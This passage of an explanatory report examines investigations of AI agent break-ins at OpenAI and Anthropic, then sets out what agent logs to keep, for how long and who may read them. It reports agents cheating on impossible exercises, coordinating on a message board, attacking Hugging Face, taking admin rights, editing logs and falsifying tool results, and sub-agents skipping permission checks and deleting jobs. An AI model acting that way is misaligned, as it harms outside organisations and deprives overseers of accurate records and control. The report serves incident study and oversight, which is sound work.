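False tool results weaken the assumption that a transcript shows what an agent did. A tamper-evident log would have preserved a false result just as it would a true one. The chain of thought helped because some agents remarked in it that an alteration had worked, and the investigators found no sign that agents had tried to falsify it. An investigator with only the tool calls would not have seen those remarks.

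Where OpenAI kept the records also affected how easily agents could tamper with them. Agents edited logs inside their containers, but this did not affect the transcripts that the investigators read, which a separate mechanism had produced. The message board was less secure. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. The investigators saw no successful deletions and doubted that there were any, but they had no transcripts from the last days before the copy.

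#### A model that nobody could rerun

About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model and barred its own researchers from using it. This was a reasonable precaution because the model had just attacked another company, but it prevented investigators from restoring a run and changing one thing, as the refund engineer did with the ledger.

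They concluded that ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour because impossible exercises pushed agents to look for ways to cheat, and that search led them to the message board. The explanation is convincing, but it comes from reading records of what happened. To test it, someone would have to give the same model solvable exercises, or tell it that nobody would check its transcript, and count how often it still joined in. Experiments on GPT-5.6 Sol would be easier to arrange, but the results might not apply to the other model.

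#### Training causes outside the agreed scope

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the role of ExploitGym. None of them covered how the behaviour arose in training. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to work with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted requests from strangers on the board. The investigators could not follow this up, and OpenAI removed some details of the main model's training from their report.

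The agents may have learned a general habit of cooperating, or they may have cooperated because it seemed useful for cheating on this test. A general habit would call for changes to the training and might reappear in ordinary office work. The transcripts contain signs of both explanations, since agents wrote about helping their peers and about tricking the scorer.

### How the choice of transcripts changed the findings

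On the first visit, the investigators started with about 80 transcripts and later received roughly 200 more. OpenAI had assembled the combined set of about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's systems. That search was sensible for reconstructing the break-in, but it over-represented agents that were already attacking and left out much of the earlier planning, so the transcripts were poor evidence of why it happened.

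The investigators discovered that the set of transcripts was incomplete by checking it against 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators could find who wrote only three of those in the transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

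For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. It had chosen them with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board, whether or not those agents showed signs of intrusion. The investigators could now see which agents had written and read each message, and piece together the larger cheating projects that the attack grew out of. They also discovered the altered tool records, which an earlier search for deception had missed, and realized that they had mistaken an important agent's name for the name of a project phase.

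*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as saying that the investigators' understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" with the fuller data. The investigators had asked for broader data on 3 August, but OpenAI preferred to go ahead with the existing data because collecting more would take time. They then wrote in their second draft that they had data on only a minority of the relevant activity. Five days later, OpenAI invited them back. If they had published that draft, they would have been honest about its limits but would have missed the altered records.

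The larger set still contained only agents that had used the board. Tens of thousands of others ran that week, and the investigators had no comparable sample of them. The investigators could therefore describe what agents did on the board, but not how those agents differed from the ones that never used it. A few hundred randomly chosen transcripts from the other agents would have helped with that comparison.

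### Too much for people to read

Many of the transcripts contained millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. A transcript of two million tokens is very roughly 1.5 million words, which would take one person 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 transcripts that long would take about 65 working years.

The investigators had six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do most of the reading. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One copy missed a large amount of data while making a chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The investigators did not have time to read much of the output from several of their searches.

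The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description, and the model's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another copy of the model to review the case, it suggested that the first copy might have been too harsh. The investigators saw no clear lie, but could not rule out that the model had misled them on purpose. They could have reduced this risk by having another developer's model repeat part of the work, although that would have meant sending it OpenAI's confidential transcripts.

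### Why the investigation had limits

The investigators' report documents several reasons for the limits, and none of them is fear of lawsuits:

| Limit | Documented reason |
|---|---|
| No more than 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the private version had over 100 | Intellectual property |
| No details of agents' budgets or of some training and reset methods | Intellectual property |
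| Only events from 26 June to 13 July | OpenAI chose the first known case of an agent gaining administrator access to its software store, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face |
| No times for individual actions | Too little time and computing power |
| Fuller data only on the third visit | OpenAI needed time to assemble it |

Outsiders may still suspect that OpenAI was thinking about liability. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's investigation. A regulator or a lawyer for Hugging Face would probably ask about those first. The agreement's dates also left out agents' use of message boards in training since May and their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

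Nothing in the published record shows that liability was the motive, and OpenAI disclosed some damaging facts itself. Companies also redact heavily when there is no victim. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns the speed of research, not an incident, yet Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. A company might remove the same paragraph because it feared competitors or because it feared the courts, and a reader could not tell which.

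Wijk and colleagues partly addressed this problem by stating that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their statement resembles the list that a party must produce when it claims privilege, except that no judge can check the statement.

### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report and commented on its structure, emphasis and tone. The investigators also worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They wrote that such concerns "impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting and editing, but they stood by their substantive conclusions.

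This admission gives more reason to doubt the report's tone and choice of material than its counts. The investigators published details that embarrassed OpenAI, including the number of agents involved and the weaknesses of the first set of data, but readers cannot know which sentences would otherwise have been blunter. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the US, has less of this problem because it doesn't need an airline's invitation to examine a crash.

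Jackson and Ford objected that OpenAI "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". They thought three people and six days were far too little for an incident of this size, but credited OpenAI for bringing in outsiders at all. Cotra, one of the investigators, agreed with part of the criticism and said the public should not have to rely on companies to share data voluntarily. In September, METR's president told a US Senate subcommittee that policymakers needed reliable, factual information about how AI systems had behaved (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

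### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI's own technical report, published the same day, covered some of what the outside investigators could not, including the company's mistakes. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged missing or failing to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Jackson and Ford list three: a team saw an agent using a message board in late May, another found related activity on 27 June after an automatic alert, and an outage set off a security investigation on 5 July.

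OpenAI had recorded evidence of the behaviour for weeks before the attack, but nobody had put it together. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered almost by accident that its own agents were the attackers, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news story on the technical report, says OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (getting models to behave as their developers intend) as of security. The company also planned to monitor more of its agents' reasoning and centralise its response to incidents. It said the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack. Wijk and colleagues thought one set of those safeguards would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but testing this was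 outside their scope.

The two reports do not independently confirm each other. OpenAI's report drew partly on the outside investigation, and the investigators relied on data OpenAI had selected. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

### Hugging Face's logs as a second record

Hugging Face had its own evidence. Fortune (2026) reported that on 16 July the company announced an attack by an autonomous AI agent, five days before OpenAI said its models were responsible. Hugging Face's forensic analysis counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder.

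These logs are valuable because OpenAI did not choose what went into them. Hugging Face also had different interests from OpenAI, like the bank in the refund case. The two sides' records agree on at least one important point, since Hugging Face said it cut off the attackers on 13 July and the agents' transcripts show them losing access at that time.

Hugging Face's server logs could also help establish the missing times. Servers normally record when each request arrives, so an investigator could match requests to actions in the transcripts and correct the estimated times. Where tool records were altered, the same comparison could show whether an agent had really sent the request in its transcript. This would work only for actions that reached Hugging Face, which excludes most of the planning.

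Hugging Face could not tell from its own logs alone why the attack happened. The logs recorded what arrived at its servers, and before OpenAI came forward, the company knew that an AI agent was responsible but not that the agent was trying to pass a test. Hugging Face's published account was not fully independent, because OpenAI contributed to it, as Fortune (2026) later noted. A court or regulator that wanted an independent second record would need the original logs.

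### What a full investigation would need

METR set out its requirements for incident investigations in July, before its staff began work at OpenAI. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead investigations of the most serious incidents, or at least review them in depth. According to METR, these researchers should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They also need complete transcripts or the original test environments, and interviews with staff.

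METR wants researchers to look for causes in training by searching the training data with AI classifiers, for example to count how often similar incidents occurred there. Ideally the developer would also train versions of the model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR accepts that this work could take weeks or months and that a narrower inquiry could publish basic facts sooner. The OpenAI investigation was of this narrower kind. The investigators had interviews and, eventually, nearly complete transcripts for the agents on the board, but no access to the main model or its training data.

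Anthropic's experience shows how much being able to rerun a model can matter. The three break-ins it disclosed in July all happened during hacking exercises. Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first largely took these statements as sincere and called the incidents closer to operational failures.

Anthropic researchers later restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points in its transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual tool results from the incident to copies of the model without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task, and said it should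 not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's words alone.

An unreleased Anthropic model had stopped its attack once it realised that the target was real, which seemed reassuring. But when researchers reran it from earlier points, it usually carried on, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. Even with access to its own training data, Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning.

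METR has an agreement to investigate these three incidents and a fourth that Anthropic found when it searched more of its old evaluation runs. The terms are much broader than those at OpenAI. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. It has released other work on Anthropic since the incidents, but none of it can replace that investigation. For example, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's own report and was written under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing from the review, but the reviewers had no transcripts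 to check the company's account against.

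## What to keep from an agent's run, for how long, and who may read it

METR can investigate the Claude break-ins because Anthropic still had the transcripts, some of them months old. Many companies would have deleted theirs by then, or would never have recorded the parts that mattered. A company has to choose what to keep before it knows which run will go wrong, and it can rarely correct that choice later.

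### Nine things to record

The table uses the double refund as its example. "Proof" means showing what happened and who authorised it, and "diagnosis" means finding out why.

| Field | What to keep | Purpose | What the company loses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and authority | The agent's own login, the supervisor's account, and the rule that allows refunds up to £5,000 with one approval | Proof | It can't show who acted or whether they had permission |
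| Model and scaffold version | The exact model, the scaffold release and settings such as temperature | Mostly diagnosis | Engineers may rerun a different system from the one that failed |
| Full context | Every instruction, message and document as the model received it | Both | Nobody can tell whether the ledger's date reached the model |
| Raw reasoning | The chain of thought, or a labelled summary if the provider withholds it | Mostly diagnosis | Engineers have fewer clues about which causes to test first |
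| Tool calls and results | The ledger query, the rows, the payment request and the bank's reply | Both | It can't tell a bad decision from bad data |
| Approvals | The decision, the screen as the supervisor saw it, and how long it was open | Both | A careful supervisor looks careless |
| Environment state | The live ledger and the tool's copy of it at step 17 | Diagnosis | Engineers can't run a fair test of the cause |
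| Times | A synchronised time and a sequence number for each action | Both | Either side can dispute whether approval came before payment |
| Gaps | Outages, sampling, redactions and deletions, with the reason for each | Both | Readers may think that an unrecorded event never happened |

Kirgis and colleagues point out that it can be difficult to work out later exactly what an agent saw, because its instructions come from several places, including the task, the scaffold and the model's provider. The simplest solution is to save the finished request when the scaffold sends it to the model, although this misses anything the provider adds afterwards. For test runs, Kirgis and colleagues also want the log to include the grader's input, scoring rules and decision, because graders make mistakes too.

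Environment state often disappears first. OpenAI, for instance, deletes the files in its hosted containers when they expire, so a business that runs agents there has to copy out anything it may need. Copying a whole database after every run would be excessive. For a refund, the business could save the rows that the tool read and the version of the ledger they came from, and use its ordinary database backups to recover the live ledger as it stood at that moment.

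Anthropic could not fully explain at least one failure because it had not logged an employee's AI use. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's commentary on the company's own report, describes how the employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started sub-agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. A list of accounts without logging would not have explained the deletion, but it might have led someone to turn on logging for the employee's account beforehand.

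### What standard logging leaves out

A company may get its logging format from OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for recording what software does. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists the fields for a single call to a model and gives each one a requirement level:

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Required | The type of operation and the model's provider |
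| Required in some cases | The model requested, the conversation's identifier and the type of any error |
| Recommended | The model that answered, the temperature, the number of tokens and the reason the output stopped |
| Opt-in | System instructions, input messages, output messages and tool definitions |

A tool that recorded everything except the opt-in fields might record that a certain model received 6,000 tokens before the payment and produced 80. It would not record the ledger rows, because the model receives tool results in its input messages, which are opt-in. The list also has no field for what an approver saw or for the state of a database, so the company would have to add those itself.

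There are good reasons for this default. OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain personal data, and advises against recording tool definitions by default because they can be large. A hospital would not want every engineer to be able to read its patients' messages on a dashboard. But a company that accepts the default also limits what it will be able to investigate, perhaps without noticing. It could instead keep the messages in a restricted store and include only their identifiers in the ordinary log. The conventions are still in development, so the company should note which version its software followed.

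### Where to write the record

The authoritative copy should be stored where the agent can't change it. OpenAI's agents edited the log files in their containers, but not the separately produced transcripts.

The refund company could put a gateway, a program that passes on every request and reply, between the agent and everything it uses. The gateway would write the authoritative copy to an account the agent has no password for. The lookup tool and the payment system should also keep their own logs. An engineer could then spot a falsified tool result, like those in the OpenAI transcripts, by comparing the rows the tool sent with the rows in the transcript.

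Turning off a safeguard should not also turn off the logging meant to check it. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, from May 2025 to April 2026 Anthropic's outside data contractors used its models without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. About 133 million exchanges took place in that time. With no flags recorded, Anthropic could review the exchanges only because it had kept transcripts. A newer model searched them and flagged 62 that did not come from deliberate safety tests, and Anthropic found no worrying misuse in those.

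Staff should store their own analysis in a separate file and link it to the transcript by the run's identifier, partly because people change their minds. Anthropic, for example, changed its mind about whether its models had really believed they were in a simulation. If someone had typed the first explanation into the log, a later reader could have mistaken it for part of the run.

The other reason to store facts and analysis separately is legal. A company can more cheaply follow an order like the one in the DuPont case, which covered the facts but not the analysis, if its staff never mixed the two. Separate storage also makes it harder for a company to withhold a whole log on the grounds that it contains a lawyer's advice, though it doesn't make an analysis privileged.

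### How much space the records need

For text, storage costs are rarely a good reason to delete a record. A token takes up roughly four bytes, so a very long run of 5 million tokens needs

5,000,000 × 4 bytes = 20 MB

At that length, 1,300 runs, about as many as the OpenAI investigators received, would need 26 GB. That fits on a phone.

The total can grow very quickly if the software saves the model's whole context at every call. The model receives the earlier messages again each time, so one copy of a ledger may appear in hundreds of saved requests. Suppose the model can read at most one million tokens at once, or 4 MB, and the run has 1,000 calls. The saved requests could then take up

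1,000 × 4 MB = 4 GB

per run, which is 200 times as much as the text itself.

The company can avoid this by saving only what changed since the previous call. The changes have to include removals, because scaffolds often shorten a long conversation by deleting or summarising old messages. An engineer who had only the additions might think a warning was still in the model's context when the scaffold had removed it ten steps earlier. It is also sensible to save the whole context occasionally in case an entry is damaged. Doing so every 100 calls would add at most 40 MB to the run's log.

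The costs below assume a price of $0.02 per gigabyte per month:

| Method | One run | 1,300 runs | Monthly cost of 1,300 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes only | 20 MB | 26 GB | $0.52 |
| Changes, with a full copy every 100 calls | Up to 60 MB | Up to 78 GB | $1.56 |
| Full context at every call | Up to 4 GB | Up to 5.2 TB | $104 |

Images and databases take up more space than text. An agent that works through a web browser and saves 1,000 screenshots of 200 KB each adds 200 MB, ten times as much as the text. AWS describes debugging logs as expensive to keep for more than two weeks, which could be true for a very large service. A million runs a day at 60 MB each would fill about 22 million gigabytes in a year, and storing that would cost around $440,000 a month. A single company's refund agent is unlikely to produce nearly that much data.

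Reading the records usually costs much more than keeping them. The 1,300 runs contain 6.5 billion tokens, so at an assumed $2 per million tokens, a model could read them all once for $13,000. That would pay for almost 700 years of storage by the second method. The investigators at OpenAI used about $400,000 of model credits because they had many questions about the same transcripts. A company that can't afford to read every run can still keep them all and read the ones that turn out to matter.

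### How long failures stay hidden

A record helps only if it still exists when someone discovers the failure and stops the deletion. So a company needs

retention period > time until discovery + time needed to stop deletion

Incidents can go undiscovered for a long time. Anthropic checked its old tests only after OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company began on 23 July and reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It had identified three incidents by the next day. The two affected organisations that it managed to contact had not noticed anything.

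The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, between 84 and 113 days before the review began. If Anthropic had deleted test transcripts after 30 days, it would have had none from before 23 June and would have lost the record of that incident. Keeping transcripts for 90 days would have preserved the record only if the incident happened in the last week of April.

The review also missed a fourth break-in, from January 2026, because the AI agent Anthropic used to search for relevant transcripts overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR. At least six months had passed since the break-in, so even the EU AI Act's six-month minimum retention period for high-risk systems would have been too short.

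Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass selected the 9.2 million (about 2%) that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious. This is good evidence that Anthropic's records contain no other break-in of this kind, although the first pass would have missed any run with no visible sign of internet access.

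A search is also hard to judge without knowing what it covered. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, the US congressman Casar (2026) complained that the company had not fully explained which period, models and types of test the 141,006 runs came from. He also asked whether anyone had collected the test environments' network logs, which could have shown an outside connection directly, without anyone having to infer it from what the model wrote.

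A company could set its own retention period from its past discovery delays, but those figures can mislead it. If it deletes logs after 30 days, nearly all the failures it manages to explain will be ones it discovered within 30 days, and its statistics will suggest that 30 days is enough. Suppose the true delays average 60 days and follow an exponential distribution, in which long delays are rarer than short ones. With a retention period of R days, the share of failures that someone discovers too late is

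e^(−R/60)

That is 61% for 30 days, 22% for 90 days, 5% for 180 days and about 0.2% for a year. Long delays may well be more common in practice. The three Anthropic cases, including the missing biology filters, lasted about three to eleven months, so keeping logs for a year seems a reasonable starting point for any agent that can do serious damage.

### What model providers keep

A business that rents a model shouldn't count on its provider to have the transcript. Providers keep prompts and responses partly to detect misuse, and often for only 30 days. The table gives the terms of OpenAI and Anthropic's *Covered Models* for business customers in late November 2026.

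| Data | How long the provider normally keeps it | Whether a customer can get zero retention |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's misuse logs, which may include prompts and responses | Up to 30 days | Yes, with approval, for many features |
| Responses stored by OpenAI's Responses API | At least 30 days | Yes, with approval |
| OpenAI's stored agents and conversations | Until the customer deletes them | No |
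| Prompts and responses from Claude Fable and Mythos models | At least 30 days, then automatic deletion | Temporarily, for eligible Fable customers |
| Prompts and responses from other Claude models | Depends on the customer's agreement and settings | Yes, for eligible customers |

Both companies can keep data longer when the law requires it or in some cases of suspected misuse. Anthropic's rule for Fable and Mythos also applies when a customer reaches those models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

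A zero-retention contract restricts the provider, but the customer can still keep its own transcripts and should, because otherwise there may be none. OpenAI's zero-retention setting doesn't cover every feature, so a company that stores its agents' conversations with OpenAI may be leaving more data there than it realizes.

In August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to disagree about retaining customers' data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic considered 30 days of retention essential for catching attacks spread over many requests, even though it expected the rule to be unpopular. OpenAI was testing a way to detect such attacks without holding customers' data. Like Anthropic, OpenAI accepts in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that some serious risks may show only across several interactions.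 An OpenAI manager gave Axios the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another.

By November both companies had chosen similar solutions that store the data with the customer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that can store monitoring data in the customer's cloud account. Anthropic's software searches a rolling window of recent activity and sends warnings to the customer's staff for review. The system was in public beta by 25 November, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, also requires storage that the customer controls.

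This could also help with investigations, because customers would already hold many of the records they need. They would have to check how far back the data goes, since a retention period long enough for catching an attacker could still be too short for accounting purposes. An opposing lawyer would also probably ask them first for the data.

### How long legal claims last

People may sue over an agent's run long after the engineers have lost interest in it. In England the normal limit for a breach of contract claim is six years, so the refund company could face a claim in 2032 over a payment it made in 2026. A US employee who alleges discrimination usually has 180 or 300 days to file a charge with the responsible federal agency. Liability under the EU's new product liability rules can last ten years. A court can also order a company to keep records for longer than it planned.

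These limits are a good reason to keep an audit trail for six years, because it is small and can show who approved the payment, but a weaker reason to keep every customer's messages that long. A company can keep most full traces for a year, and those that relate to a known failure or dispute for longer.

### What privacy law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits the personal data companies may keep, and the UK has a similar law. A company may hold only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose (data minimisation), and must delete or anonymise the data once that purpose no longer requires it (storage limitation). The GDPR sets no general retention period, so each company has to choose one and be able to justify it. Customers can also ask a company to erase their data, but it can refuse if it needs the data for a legal claim.

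The possibility of a future lawsuit is a poor justification for keeping every conversation. The UK's data protection regulator tells organisations not to hold personal data indefinitely just in case. The refund company would have a much better argument for keeping payment traces for a year if it could show that its accountants sometimes take four months to find a duplicate payment. Measuring how long it takes to find errors would help with privacy compliance as well as with engineering.

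#### Redaction

Removing personal details before storage, as AWS recommends, makes a leak less harmful, but it can remove evidence of what caused a failure. A filter that removed all dates to hide customers' birthdays would also remove the date of the ledger. Redaction can even make text unusable, as the judge found with the first conversations OpenAI delivered to *The New York Times*.

Replacing details is often better than deleting them. The company could swap each name and account number for a code and use the same code every time. An engineer could then see that both refunds went to the same account without learning whose it was. The company would store the key to the codes separately. While it has that key, the coded records are still personal data under the GDPR, so the company needs a deletion date for them.

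Passwords and access keys should never go into a log, because engineers don't need them to explain a failure. METR (2026) describes an attacker who found a researcher's exposed agent, asked it for its access key, and used the key to consume about $600,000 worth of model credits over three weeks.

#### Sampling

A company can also protect privacy by keeping only some runs. It is safer to choose them by what the agent could do than by whether they appeared to succeed, because the double refund looked like a success until someone checked the accounts. The refund company might keep every run that moved money and a random 1% of the rest. Engineers can then compare a failure with the random runs. The investigators at OpenAI lacked such a comparison for agents that had never used the message board.

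Sampling which runs to read is a separate decision, and it carries its own risk. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that, for its evaluations, the company had generally run automated reviews only on a sample of transcripts after the fact. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists the sampling rates for its internal monitoring, which ranged from 100% for some agent traffic to 0.02% for the least closely watched. The blogger notes that the cybersecurity incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all occurred in a category with a rate of 0.2%. If a reviewer picks whole runs at that rate, the chance of picking at least one of six bad runs is

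1 − 0.998⁶ ≈ 1.2%

The three incidents Anthropic reported in July involved six runs. Anthropic could still find those runs because it had kept their transcripts, though it had not reviewed them closely.

#### Who may read the records

Limiting access protects people without destroying the record. METR sorts its data into four levels. The lowest contains published material, and the second contains unpublished results and transcripts from public models. The third contains results from private models and any hidden chain of thought, and the fourth contains especially sensitive information, such as a developer's training methods and internal incidents. In an earlier post, METR (2026) says its researchers can open only the transcripts of models they have permission to use.

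These levels work only if someone puts each record in the right one. In May 2026 METR accidentally exposed a way to query its transcript database through a public website. The database should have held nothing above the second level, but it contained some output from sensitive models. An independent security researcher reported the fault, and METR found no sign that attackers had used it.

Recording who reads which traces also helps. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that a small group of approved reviewers can read retained Fable and Mythos conversations only through a controlled process, for example after an automatic warning. Each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter. The refund company could do the same for its engineers, and should also tell them not to use the traces for unrelated purposes such as monitoring how fast the supervisor works.

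#### When privacy controls slowed a repair

Strict access rules can make a failure take longer to fix. In August and early September 2025, three overlapping bugs lowered the quality of Claude's answers. One sent some requests to the wrong type of server, affecting 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour.

Anthropic's public notice, *Model output quality* (2025), records that the company published a postmortem on 17 September about a decline in Claude's output quality. Willison (2025) quotes the part on privacy. Anthropic's tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's internal privacy rules also limited how and when engineers could see users' conversations, especially those that users had not reported as feedback. This made it hard for the engineers to examine the exchanges that had gone wrong.

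The postmortem doesn't show how much time Anthropic lost to this, and three simultaneous bugs would have been confusing anyway. Anthropic kept its privacy rules, encouraged users to send in bad answers, and said it would build better tools for investigating those reports. Another option is an emergency procedure in which an engineer names the conversations they need and the reason, a second person approves, and the access ends after a few days. A company should set this up in advance, because during an outage people will be tempted to give everyone access to everything.

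### Separate rules for tests and customers

Test runs avoid much of the conflict with privacy because evaluations normally use invented people and companies, so a developer can keep the whole transcript for years. Anthropic could search hundreds of millions of transcripts from evaluations, training and similar work without giving more staff access to its customers' conversations. Internal runs are also easier to keep than customer conversations, but they can contain employees' private messages and trade secrets.

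Test runs can also pick up real data by mistake. In one of the July incidents, Anthropic found that Claude had reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's production data. Investigators needed the transcripts of that run, so deleting them at once would have been wrong. A developer in that position should move the transcripts to a restricted store, tell the affected company, and make sure it replaces any exposed passwords.

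The refund company could start with the schedule below. The law doesn't set most of these retention periods, and a bank or a hospital would need different ones.

| Record | How long to keep it | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Payments and approvals, with the screen the supervisor saw | Six years | Auditors and lawyers, and the supervisor for her own approvals |
| Full trace of any run that moved money | One year, with codes in place of names after 30 days | Engineers working on a failure, with a log of each access |
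| Full trace of other customer runs | 30 days, then a random 1% for one year with codes in place of names | The same engineers |
| Other screenshots and copies of databases | 30 days | The same engineers |
| Evaluation and internal runs | At least two years | Testers, safety staff and outside investigators |
| All records of a known failure | Until the repairs are finished and the time for legal claims has passed | Named investigators, with redacted copies for others |
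| Staff's written analysis | As long as it is useful, in a separate file | Everyone who could learn from it, after legal advice |

If the accountants noticed the second £4,800 payment after four months, the engineer would still have the ledger rows and the supervisor would still have her screen. The copy of the database would be gone, so a rerun would have to use the saved rows. It would be less faithful to the original run, but would probably still show that the old ledger caused the payment. The finance team could use the key to find the customer's name from their code and ask for the money back.
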